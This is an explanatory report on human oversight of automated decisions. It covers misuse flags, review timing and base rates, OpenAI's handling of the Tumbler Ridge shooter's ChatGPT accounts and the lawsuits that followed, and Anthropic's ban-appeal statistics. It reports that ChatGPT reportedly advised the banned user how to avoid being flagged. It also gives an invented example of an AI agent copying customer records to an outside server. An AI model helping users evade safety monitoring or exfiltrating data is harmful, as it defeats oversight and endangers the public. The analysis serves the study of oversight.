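# Human review of AI decisions: handling misuse reports, checking automated decisions and reversing errors in time

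## What a reviewer must know, be able to do, and do in time

Human oversight is the practice of having people monitor an automated system, judge its decisions and intervene when a decision is wrong or dangerous. Companies and public bodies now let automated systems close accounts, refuse insurance claims, block drivers from working and carry out tasks on computers, and many promise that a person can check the outcome. The check is meant to reduce risk. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes this aim in its definition of oversight and assesses oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. By that measure, a person's presence has no value in itself. An employee may sign off every decision and still prevent no harm because they cannot see what went wrong, have no power to change it, or get to it too late.

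Much of the work begins with a flag, an automated mark that singles out an account, message or action for attention. Flags usually come from a classifier, a model that sorts content or behaviour into categories such as "violates policy" and "does not violate policy". A misuse report is a notice, from a user or a detection system, that someone may be using a service to do harm. A reviewer, often called a moderator on social platforms, judges flags, reports, automated decisions or appeals. Reviewers who lack the expertise or authority to settle a case can escalate it, which means passing it to someone who has them.

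### Before, during and after a decision

A person can review a decision before it takes effect, while the system is running, or afterwards. In review before a decision takes effect, the system waits for a person's approval. For example, software may recommend that an insurer refuse a claim, but no letter goes out until a doctor agrees. Under supervision, the system acts without waiting, while a person watches and can stop it, like the safety driver in a self-driving car. In an appeal, the affected person asks someone to look at the decision again. This depends on that person knowing about the decision, finding a way to complain and being willing to use it.

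According to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the authority that supervises data protection in EU institutions, the critical time for review is before an output takes effect, when a person can still prevent the damage. When there are too many decisions to review each one in time, organisations may check a sample afterwards. But by the time a reviewer finds an error, the harm may already have happened, and people whose cases fall outside the sample may get no correction.

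The remedy also depends on when the reviewer acts. An override stops or changes a decision before or while it takes effect. A reversal undoes it after it has taken effect, for instance by reopening a closed account. Some effects cannot be undone, such as when a patient has gone without treatment or a stranger has read a leaked file. The only remedy then is compensation, which is money or something else that makes up for a loss without removing it. Many cases fall in between. For example, a platform can restore a shopkeeper's account in a minute, but not the sales lost during the weeks without it. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the human-oversight rule in the EU's AI Act, mentions overriding and reversing an output together, though the two can have very different results for the person affected.

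The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that a company reverses, and it is easy to mistake for an error rate. Suppose a platform closes 1,000 accounts, 50 owners appeal and 10 get their accounts back. The overturn rate is 20%, but the platform has reversed only 1% of its closures, and nobody knows how many of the 950 owners who never appealed had a good case.

Irreversible effects are a particular worry with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by using software tools. Emergency kill switches and rollbacks (which return a system to an earlier state) may not work on agents, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), because they can act faster than people can follow and can take steps that nobody can undo. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes a confirmation prompt before any high-impact action, so that a person decides while an override is still possible, and an undo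 function where technically feasible.

### The four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, proposed four conditions that a person must meet at the same time to oversee a system effectively. The European Data Protection Supervisor reports them in practical terms. The system must give operators the means to intervene and override its decisions. Operators must also have access to the information needed to understand and evaluate those decisions, the agency, or authority, to override them when appropriate, and intentions that fit the role.

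The means a reviewer needs to intervene depend on the system. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the admissions officer can disregard the ranking. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence, such as a broken stop button or the option to object in an organisation that routinely ignores its reviewers' objections.

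Reviewers need both the right information on the screen and enough time to read it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people with a background in psychology or computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds an answer. Participants often went through the tests one by one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops involved four groups of three people, so they are better evidence of how such work feels than of how many errors reviewers miss.

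The European Data Protection Supervisor illustrates the issue of authority with Poland, where public employment offices used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories with different levels of support. Advisers could formally change a job seeker's category, but they had excessive workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes for fear of scrutiny from above.

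Sterz and colleagues define this third condition slightly differently, as self-control, the ability to choose a course of action and carry it through. A person can lose it through lack of sleep or in a job so dull that the mind wanders. An employer's permission to override fits better under their first condition, power over the system. Reviewers need both, because a reviewer with full authority may be too exhausted by the end of a shift to use it, and an alert one may be discouraged by a manager who resents every override.

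Reviewers can have the wrong intentions without malice. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the incomes that welfare recipients had declared, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices. The European Data Protection Supervisor reports that many processed them without proper review, under policies and targets that put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy.

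Review is nominal when the person signing off lacks the time, information or authority to decide otherwise. The difference between nominal and real review matters legally in Europe, where data-protection law restricts decisions made by a machine alone. Nominal review can be hard to recognise from outside. An external audit of Viogén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, which could mean that the system is very good or that the officers have stopped thinking. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) describes a more informative test, which is to plant proposals that a reviewer ought to refuse, then measure how many the reviewer refuses and how long each decision takes.

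Sterz and colleagues argue that power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. A reviewer without them is therefore not responsible for the failure, whatever their job title. An organisation may still find it convenient to blame the reviewer. *AI Agents Under EU Law* uses the legal scholar Fink's term "liability sponge" for someone in that position.

### Why monitoring wears out the monitor

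A person may meet all four conditions on the first day and later stop meeting them because of the work itself. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how this happens in automated industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machinery and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that watching undermines the operator's ability to take over.

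Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Industrial plants therefore need automatic alarms, but someone must then notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators keep a written log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

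A reviewer also needs to be aware of the current situation. An operator who controls a process by hand keeps a mental picture of it, based more on predictions and earlier decisions than on raw readings, and that picture takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been monitoring and must suddenly act has minimal information to go on. Skills also fade without practice, and the operator has to take over just when something unusual has happened and more skill than normal is needed.

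Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for a person to monitor a computer that makes the decisions because it handles more factors, faster, than a person can. The monitor cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the computer was used because human judgement is not adequate for the decisions, it is unclear on what basis the monitor would disagree.

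The point about awareness seems to apply to people who review accounts or claims too, though they don't control a physical process and so have no fine control movements to forget. A reviewer who opens a case with no background, sees the machine's decision at the top and has only a few seconds to decide doesn't know enough about the situation to test that decision. These conditions favor automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and not look for evidence against it, which experiments have found even in experienced radiologists. Sterz and colleagues point out that the bias is most likely with a system that performs well, because it is then reasonable to focus on other things. They also cite studies in which people did catch a machine's errors, and describe the research overall as mixed.

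### The timing condition

A reviewer who sees the problem and has every power to fix it can still be late. For human review to prevent harm, four delays must together be shorter than the time to harm:

detection + queueing + judgement + execution < time to harm

Detection is the time until a person or system identifies the problem. Queueing is the wait until a reviewer opens the case, judgement is the time the reviewer needs to decide (including any escalation), and execution is the time until the decision takes effect. Time to harm is the period in which someone can still prevent or undo the damage. The sum of the four delays and the time to harm must be measured from the same moment. If time to harm is measured from the warning, detection has already happened and is left out of the sum.

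In an invented example, an AI agent begins copying customer records to an outside server, and the full copy will take 60 minutes. A monitor flags it after 2 minutes, the flag waits 180 minutes in a queue, the reviewer needs 10 minutes and the stop command takes 1. The command therefore takes effect after 193 minutes, when the copy is already complete. A reviewer who worked twice as fast would save only 5 minutes, and a monitor that flagged the copying instantly would save only 2, so neither would stop it in time. With no queue, the same people and tools would have stopped the copying after 13 minutes, though some records would already have been copied.

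Speed at one stage cannot make up for failure at another. Early detection doesn't help if the reviewer misjudges the problem or the stop command never reaches the agent, and a stop button goes unused if nobody detects the problem. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) contains a similar sequence (detect, understand, decide, intervene) with two qualifications: the stages can overlap, because an automatic limit can act on a warning before anyone understands it, and stopping the source late may prevent further damage without undoing earlier consequences.

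Queueing is the delay most likely to grow when speed matters most. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) covers the time between a correct flag and the point when staff have reviewed and patched the problem, during which an agent can keep working at machine speed. Review teams are small compared with the activity they oversee, and a company cannot enlarge them quickly during an incident. A surge of flags therefore lengthens the wait for every case in the queue, including urgent ones.

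The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2007 report *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* covers what plant staff do by hand during a fire. It defines available time as the period from the cue for an action to the adverse consequences if nobody acts. Staff must diagnose the problem and carry out the action within that period, which includes fetching equipment, walking to the right place and checking that the action worked. The report also distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown that the action is feasible. A reliable action has a high success rate with different crews and under varying conditions, so the plan needs spare time for locked doors, stiff handwheels and people who react differently to smoke. A company that demonstrates one reviewer stopping one AI agent has shown that the action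 is feasible, but not that it is reliable.

For AI agents, *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* proposes a similar test, run under a realistic workload with several agents operating at once. It compares the shortest observed time to a harmful effect with the delays for alerting and stopping. The test should use the shortest time because an average would hide the cases that review cannot catch.

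When the total time is too long, the system can pause before the consequential step and wait for a person, or an automatic mechanism can stop that step and leave the human review for later. Faster reviewers rarely solve the problem. Bainbridge similarly argued that failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

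### Why flags need review: an example

Automatic stops also do harm, because most alarms about rare dangers are false. Suppose, for illustration, that a service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are dangerous. A classifier catches 95 of the 100 and wrongly flags only 0.5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous accounts | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless accounts | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |

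Of the classifier's roughly 5,095 flags, only 95 are right, which is 1.9%. This is because the base rate, the share of all accounts that are dangerous, is very low. Harmless accounts outnumber dangerous ones by about 10,000 to 1, so wrongly flagging a small fraction of them produces far more flags than correctly flagging most of the dangerous ones. If the company automatically closed every flagged account, it would shut out about 5,000 innocent people to stop 95 dangerous ones.

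Someone therefore has to review the flags, which takes about 850 hours at ten minutes a flag. Ten reviewers doing nothing else for eight hours a day would need almost eleven working days. If the flags arrive together and the team takes them in random order, a dangerous account waits more than five working days on average. A wait that long fails the timing condition when an attack is planned for the next day, even if the reviewers make no errors.

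Two errors are possible: acting against the innocent (a false positive) and failing to act on a real danger (a false negative). Which is worse depends on the setting. The European Data Protection Supervisor contrasts a bank that blocks a legitimate payment, which annoys a customer, with a screening system that misses a breast cancer. Reducing one error usually increases the other. If the company set its classifier to flag only the clearest cases, it might flag 500 harmless accounts instead of 5,000, but catch 70 dangerous ones instead of 95. Review would then take 95 hours, and 30 dangerous accounts would go unflagged.

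Reviewers also make both kinds of error. If they correctly judge 95% of the dangerous accounts and 95% of the harmless ones among the original flags, they will close about 90 dangerous accounts and 250 harmless ones, so nearly three in four closures are still mistakes. The owners of the 250 harmless accounts can appeal, but no one will appeal over the ten or so dangerous accounts that stay open (five that the classifier missed and about five that reviewers cleared). The company may learn of those only through a misuse report or after the harm has happened.

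## OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooter: a warning reviewed but not passed on

In June 2025 OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, banned a user in British Columbia, Canada, after its automated system flagged her conversations about gun violence. Staff considered calling the police, but the company decided against it. Eight months later the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in the small town of Tumbler Ridge. The system had correctly flagged one of the rare dangerous accounts, and staff had reviewed it long before the attack, which leaves the question of why the company closed the account without telling the police.

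### From the flag to the shooting

Over several days in June 2025, Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT, and the automated system sent the conversations to staff. The Wall Street Journal first reported that about a dozen employees then discussed alerting Canadian police and that management decided not to, according to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI closed the account the same month.

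Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns, tactics* (Mother Jones, 2026) gives the fullest description of how she used it, based on three unnamed sources and chat material the reporter reviewed. She reportedly told ChatGPT about the ban and said she had named a real shopping mall as the target and herself as the attacker, in a scenario that was not real. ChatGPT explained why such content gets flagged and suggested ways to avoid being flagged. She kept using the account for violent material for about eight months, including questions about weapons and earlier school shootings. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions.

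On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, and then herself. Bond (2026) reported for the US broadcaster NPR, in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, that around two dozen people were injured. OpenAI says it did not know about the second account until after the attack.

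### The apology and the lawsuits

Ten days after the shooting, OpenAI confirmed that it had banned the first account and had considered referring it to the police. Company leaders met Canadian ministers on 24 February. Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, said afterwards he was disappointed that he had heard of no substantial new safety measures.

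OpenAI made its fullest admission two days later in a letter to Solomon. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, confirmed the automated flag, the human review, the ban and the decision not to refer the account to the police. She also disclosed the second account, which OpenAI had found after the attacker's name became public and had then reported to the police. She wrote that the company had already made its referral criteria more flexible and would keep strengthening them. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on how sensitive OpenAI's automated systems are to signs of violence. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would refer the account banned in June 2025 if the company discovered it today.

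In April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

The parents of a critically wounded girl sued OpenAI in March, according to Fortune's *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). Seven families filed suits against OpenAI and Altman in California in late April. People who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed thirty more on 2 September. Eby blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, says it walked away* (2026). British Columbia sued on 21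 September. Its central claim is that OpenAI's leadership rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

By November the court in California had 41 suits before it, including one from the local school district, and OpenAI had asked it to dismiss them all. The company denies the allegations and argues that the cases belong in Canadian courts. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley scheduled a hearing on the Canadian courts argument for 17 December. As of early December she had not decided whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone or whether it had breached such a duty.

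She did rule on OpenAI's request to seal the chat records, which it made partly to protect the continuing police investigation. On 3 December Corley refused, finding no specific, compelling reasons that outweighed public access, as Barrie 360's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT chats* (2026) reported. No Canadian authority had asked her to seal the records, and British Columbia opposed sealing them. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the complaints were to become public on 8 December with few redactions, while the two sides still had to propose which parts of the full chat history to withhold. Corley allowed redactions for practical instructions on making weapons.

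A separate inquiry by British Columbia's privacy commissioner has moved more slowly. Soon after the attack, the commissioner asked OpenAI for its policies and for details of the shooter's interactions with its products. According to CityNews' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), OpenAI did not comply, the commissioner ordered it to do so in September, and the company asked a court in October to review the order. By contrast, a spokesman for the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, which is investigating the shooting, said in Global News' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* that every company that had received a request from investigators had complied.

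### How OpenAI reviews a flag

OpenAI described its review process in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which it published on 28 April, the day before the families sued in California. The process had changed since June 2025, so the description is not a reliable guide to what staff did then.

The process begins with automated detection. OpenAI uses classifiers and reasoning models (language models that work through a problem in steps before answering), which can assess text that nobody has seen before. It also uses hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited files, and blocklists of items the company has already banned. Hash-matching and blocklists only detect what is already listed, so they would probably miss a violent scene that a user invents in her own words. Detecting such a scene depends on the classifiers and reasoning models.

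Trained reviewers then read the flagged activity alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because an automated tool may detect a worrying signal but miss what the person intends. OpenAI limits reviewers' access to user information and has them work in secure systems. A reviewer can dismiss the flag or give it low priority, pass it on for more detailed human review, or conclude that the user broke the rules or may carry out an act of violence.

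If a user's offence warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may disable the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

Cases with signs of potentially serious real-world harm go to a more thorough investigation, in which staff assess the overall risk against structured criteria. Only a small share of cases reach this stage. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. If the investigation finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

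A banned user can appeal, and OpenAI then reviews the decision again. A decision not to call the police has no equivalent appeal, since the people at risk do not know about it and the user has no reason to complain. Inside the company, only the staff who have read the conversations can challenge it. The post does not explain what happens when they disagree with a manager, or who makes the final decision. It also gives no figures for how long each stage takes or how many cases reach it.

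Banning and referral also require different judgements. To ban a user, a reviewer has to establish from the chat that the user broke a rule, whereas a referral depends on predicting what the user will do offline. A reviewer can be certain that a rule was broken and still be very unsure what the user will do, which is roughly OpenAI's account of what happened in June 2025.

### The threshold for calling the police

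OpenAI's test at the time was whether the activity indicated "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to its statement in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). In ordinary language, a threat is credible if the person may well mean it and be able to carry it out, and imminent if it is close in time. Because the test requires both, someone who seems serious about killing people but gives no hint of when could fall below the threshold. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in the account.

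OpenAI's test still uses the words "imminent" and "credible", but the company now accepts different evidence for them. O'Leary described the criteria as more flexible, to allow for users who may be about to commit an attack even though they do not discuss its target, means and timing. Suppose one user writes that he will take his father's rifle to his school on Friday, which supplies all three details. Another spends weeks describing the deaths of classmates and asking about past attackers, but never mentions a day or a weapon he could get. A reviewer looking for a plan would refer the first user and might well clear the second. Under the newer criteria, the reviewer can also refer the second because of the pattern in his messages.

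O'Leary did not say that the old criteria required all three details in every case, so it is hard to tell how far the threshold moved. Flexible criteria also leave more to the individual reviewer, and two people could read the same chats and reach opposite conclusions while both following the rules. Published numbers of referrals before and after the change would help, particularly if the police reported how many turned out to be serious.

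OpenAI's statement that it would refer the same account today is a significant concession, but the company made it after the shooting, and violent fantasies look much more like a plan once their author has killed people. OpenAI could get better evidence by mixing the June 2025 chats with similar ones from harmless users and giving them to reviewers who did not know which was which. If the reviewers referred this account but also most of the harmless ones, the new criteria would have caught the shooter, but they would also have led OpenAI to refer many harmless users.

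O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with experts on the criteria "several months ago", which suggests that at least some of the changes came before the attack. If so, the company could have reassessed accounts it had already banned for violence, and might have reported the shooter's to the police in time. Neither her letter nor the April post mentions doing this. Organisations often apply a new standard only to new cases. That is reasonable for minor offences, but much harder to defend when someone in a closed case may still be dangerous.

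### Who made the decision

Everyone agrees that people at OpenAI reviewed the account and that the company did not call the police. O'Leary, The Decoder and Bond report conflicting claims about what the reviewers recommended, who had the final say and why.

| | OpenAI's account | The Wall Street Journal's report | The plaintiffs' allegations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff concluded | The user broke the rules, but there was no credible and imminent planning | About a dozen employees discussed alerting Canadian police | Investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended calling the RCMP |
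| Who decided | Does not name the person | Management | Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, or someone under him, with Altman's approval |
| Reason | The case did not meet the threshold | A spokesperson gave the same reason | Concern for the company's public image |

The claim about Lehane is the most serious and has the least public evidence behind it. He runs the public relations and policy team, and if he overruled trained investigators to avoid bad publicity, OpenAI's review process was largely for show. But the plaintiffs make this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that they believe it to be true but have no direct knowledge of it. Lehane is not a defendant.

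Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision or that investigators reported to him. The investigations team and the legal department report to Kwon, who also denied that political or public-relations factors play any part. His denials do not address the narrower allegation that investigators recommended a referral and someone above them refused.

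That allegation is closer to what journalists have reported. An earlier article in Mother Jones (2026) also says that staff debated whether to notify the police, and that company leaders decided the case did not warrant it. The plaintiffs allege in the lawsuits that two employees who reviewed the account considered the threat credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026).

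A debate among staff followed by a decision from senior managers does not prove misconduct. Most organisations send difficult cases to senior people, who sometimes disagree with their staff for good reasons. A manager who had seen hundreds of similar chats lead to no harm might have judged in good faith that the risk was lower. But OpenAI's statement that the case did not meet the threshold does not rule out misconduct, because it leaves out whether the people who had read the conversations thought it did. Internal messages from June 2025 could show what they thought, and the plaintiffs may obtain them if the suits survive OpenAI's motions to dismiss.

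### The argument over a high threshold

A high threshold for referral protects people whom reviewers would otherwise report by mistake. OpenAI argued in February that an unannounced police visit can distress the account holder and that referrals raise privacy concerns. Such a visit could also make a mental health crisis worse. People write about violence for many ordinary reasons, and OpenAI's April post mentions fiction, history, politics and personal experience. A reviewer cannot always tell a novelist's draft from a rehearsal for an attack, and a referral gives the police private writing in either case.

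Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, and real attackers are so rare that even a careful system would mostly flag innocent people. If OpenAI passed on every alarming conversation, police would have to sort through them all and might miss the few urgent ones. Users might also stop telling ChatGPT about violent thoughts, and then it could not direct them to crisis services, as OpenAI says it does.

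These are good reasons not to send raw flags to the police, but they are much weaker for an account that about a dozen employees have discussed. By that stage, the automated tools and the first reviewers have removed nearly all the harmless cases, so the proportion of dangerous people should be far higher than among users in general. How much higher is unclear without figures from OpenAI, but the company cannot justify its decision on the few remaining cases by citing the number of accounts first flagged.

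Failing to report a real threat is also harder to put right than reporting a false one. An unnecessary police visit can do real and occasionally lasting harm, but officers can usually apologise and close the file, whereas nobody can reverse a shooting. This suggests that the company should need less certainty to call the police when many lives are at risk. It does not justify unlimited referrals, since enough needless visits would eventually outweigh one prevented attack.

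The police can also find out things that a chatbot company cannot, such as whether there are guns in the house or whether officers have been there before. Van Rootselaar had posted elsewhere online about psychotic breaks, childhood trauma and an interest in mass shooters, according to CityNews. OpenAI's reviewers may have had only the chats. A referral lets the police combine this information, and an officer can start by checking records without visiting anyone.

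In court, OpenAI has argued that it had no duty to warn the police. One plaintiff, whose wife died in the attack, compared the company to a psychotherapist, who in California must act on a patient's credible threats of violence. OpenAI's lawyers replied in November that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed therapist. They also argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots. The comparison with therapists is imperfect because a therapist knows the patient and can ask questions. But OpenAI chose to screen conversations for violence, employs people to assess how dangerous users are and consults behavioural experts about them. These are some of the things therapists do to learn of a threat, and the plaintiffs want OpenAI to have a duty to act on what it learns.

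OpenAI's lawyers also pointed out that none of the shooter's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. (British Columbia and the school district count more than 29,000 messages in the full history, perhaps because they include ChatGPT's replies.) The lack of any mention makes it harder to argue that OpenAI could have foreseen this particular attack, but it is less relevant to whether she was dangerous. Under OpenAI's current criteria, a reviewer can refer a user who never names a target.

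Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, objects to letting the company decide whether to report threats. He told Bond that only those who profit from the technology examine the companies' safety systems, and he favours a legal requirement to report violent threats. A law would make it clear who must act and when. It might also lead companies to report far too much, unless it penalised needless referrals as well as missed threats.

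Nobody can show what a referral in June 2025 would have achieved. Officers might have found weapons or arranged treatment for her. They might equally have left after the teenager told them she was writing fiction. The case against OpenAI's decision is that it denied police the chance to investigate.

### Which condition failed

The review was fast enough. OpenAI detected the account, queued it for review, judged it and banned it within June 2025, about eight months before the attack. Even a slow police investigation could have fitted into that period.

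The imminence test may have worked against timely action, though. After a company calls the police, officers still have to read the report, find the person and decide what they can legally do. Waiting until an attack is close leaves them the least time to do this. A threat that is months away leaves plenty of time, but it does not qualify under a strict reading of the test. But earlier warnings are less reliable, so acting on them means more police visits to people who would never have hurt anyone.

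OpenAI could also have intervened by contacting the RCMP, as it did after the shooting, although it had no direct point of contact with Canadian police before promising one in February. The reviewers knew enough to be alarmed, even though they could not see the shooter's life outside the chats.

The assessment of the remaining factors, authority and intentions, depends on whose account is correct. If OpenAI is right, its staff applied the company's rule honestly, but the rule was too narrow. Reviewers with all the necessary authority would have reached the same result, because the case did not meet the criteria. Better training or more staff would not have helped, and changing the criteria was the right remedy.

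If the plaintiffs are right that investigators recommended a referral and leaders refused, the reviewers knew about the danger but lacked the authority to act on it, which belonged to people further from the evidence. Looser referral criteria would not fix this, since managers could still overrule recommendations. OpenAI would need to limit who can refuse a referral, have them record their reasons, and let investigators take disagreements to someone independent. If leaders refused to protect the company's image, their intentions were wrong too, and appealing to those same leaders would be useless.

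The Journal's report fits either version. It does make it unlikely that nobody at OpenAI grasped how serious the chats might be.

### What a ban achieves if the person can return

A ban stops a user from planning violence through one account, and it may discourage someone who was only testing the limits, but it doesn't address the person's intentions or access to weapons. Users also learn from the ban that the company has noticed them. Reviewers can no longer use the account to see whether the threat is growing, so banning a potentially violent user without a referral can leave everyone else knowing less than before.

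OpenAI's system for recognising banned users who came back missed her. Services can look for matching phone numbers, payment details or devices, but this is difficult when someone uses a new e-mail address and a shared computer. O'Leary did not say which signals OpenAI uses or why they failed.

If Mother Jones' reporting is accurate, OpenAI also missed a second chance to detect Van Rootselaar. She kept producing the kind of material that had led to the first ban, so automated tools could have flagged her writing even without recognising her. Either the tools did not flag the new conversations, or no reviewer acted on them in a way that brought the account to the company's attention. ChatGPT reportedly gave her suggestions for avoiding flags, which may have helped her evade detection.

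She seems to have returned to ChatGPT soon after the ban. OpenAI figures reported by Infobae show that she averaged about 30 messages a day from January to October 2025, and about three a day from November. The drop came about five months after the ban, so the ban probably did not cause it.

OpenAI now has a few options between closing an account and calling the police. Since autumn 2025, parents have been able to link their account to a teenager's, and OpenAI may notify them if reviewers find signs of acute distress. In April it announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. Both features must be set up beforehand and are mainly for users who may harm themselves. Corley noted in her December order that Van Rootselaar had identified herself to ChatGPT as a minor with mental health problems. The parental link did not yet exist when OpenAI banned her in June 2025, and the company's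 only message about the danger was the e-mail telling her about the ban.

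## Anthropic's account bans and what its appeal figures show

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, about eight times as many as in the previous six months. In the Tumbler Ridge case the flag was right, and the dispute is over what OpenAI did next. A company that bans millions of accounts also has to worry about wrong flags and about owners who cannot get their bans reviewed. Anthropic publishes how many banned users appeal and how many succeed, but very different error rates could produce the same numbers.

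### How Anthropic finds and bans accounts

According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), its classifiers for detecting misuse are Claude models that either follow written instructions or have had extra training for the task. Several can run at once during a conversation, each looking for one type of harm. Anthropic also compares the hashes of uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material and takes reports from users. It can then act against the whole account.

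Anthropic's help page on appeals lists three grounds for a ban: repeated violations of the Usage Policy (the rules on what people may do with Claude), creating an account from an unsupported location, and violating the terms of service. A reviewer can look for a Usage Policy violation in the conversations, but the company has to infer a user's location from signals such as network addresses, payment details and identity documents. Even a classifier that never misread a conversation would not prevent mistakes about location.

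Anthropic warns users when it believes their prompts violate the policy. It warns business customers who connect their own software to Claude based on the amount of violating activity across the whole account. A banned user can log in and fill out an appeal form, after which the Safeguards team, which enforces the rules, "can further investigate" the ban. Members of an organisation that Anthropic has put on hold can request a review from the same screen. Banned users can also delete their accounts and export their data, though the type of violation may limit what they can export.

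None of this guarantees that a person will read the appeal. For European consumers, Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) mention "algorithmic and human review", where appropriate, but that passage is about removing third-party content. For account suspensions, the terms refer users to the help pages.

### The published figures

Anthropic updates its ban figures every six months on its Transparency Hub web page. The table combines the editions of February 2025 (Anthropic (2025)), August 2025 (Anthropic (2025)), January 2026 (Anthropic (2026)) and July 2026 (Anthropic (2026)). The percentages are calculated from the company's rounded totals.

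| Half-year | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Overturn rate | Share of bans reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 3% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 11% | 0.37% |

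Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose about eightfold, while successful appeals rose about 25-fold. An appeal in early 2026 was therefore roughly three times as likely to succeed as one in late 2025.

The overturn rate may have risen because Anthropic made more mistakes, perhaps by enforcing its rules more aggressively. It would also rise if the company gave reviewers more time, or told them to give users the benefit of the doubt, even if its bans were as accurate as before. A company that refused every appeal would have an overturn rate of zero, so a low rate can come from poor review as well as from accurate bans, and a rising rate may mean that the appeals process is improving.

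The percentages are also less exact than they look. Anthropic may ban an account in June and decide the appeal in July, so the appeals and reversals in one column may not belong to the same cases. When appeals are growing quickly, this delay makes the overturn rate look lower than it will eventually be. A user may also appeal several times, and one appeal may cover a whole company. If Anthropic restores 60 employees' accounts after a single appeal, that could count as one reversal or 60.

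### How many bans were wrong

The 42,000 reversals in early 2026 come to 0.37% of all bans. That would be the error rate if every reversal corrected a mistake and every other ban was correct. But if bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as Anthropic reversed the bans it reviewed, about 11% of all bans would be mistaken, or 1.2 million accounts.

Neither figure is a firm limit. Anthropic may have restored some correctly banned accounts as a second chance, which would make the lower figure too high. The higher figure would be too low if reviewers wrongly refused many appeals, or if innocent users appealed less often than guilty ones. For example, an innocent person who had used a free account twice might go to a competitor instead of appealing, while someone running hundreds of fake accounts might appeal every ban in the hope that a few appeals succeed.

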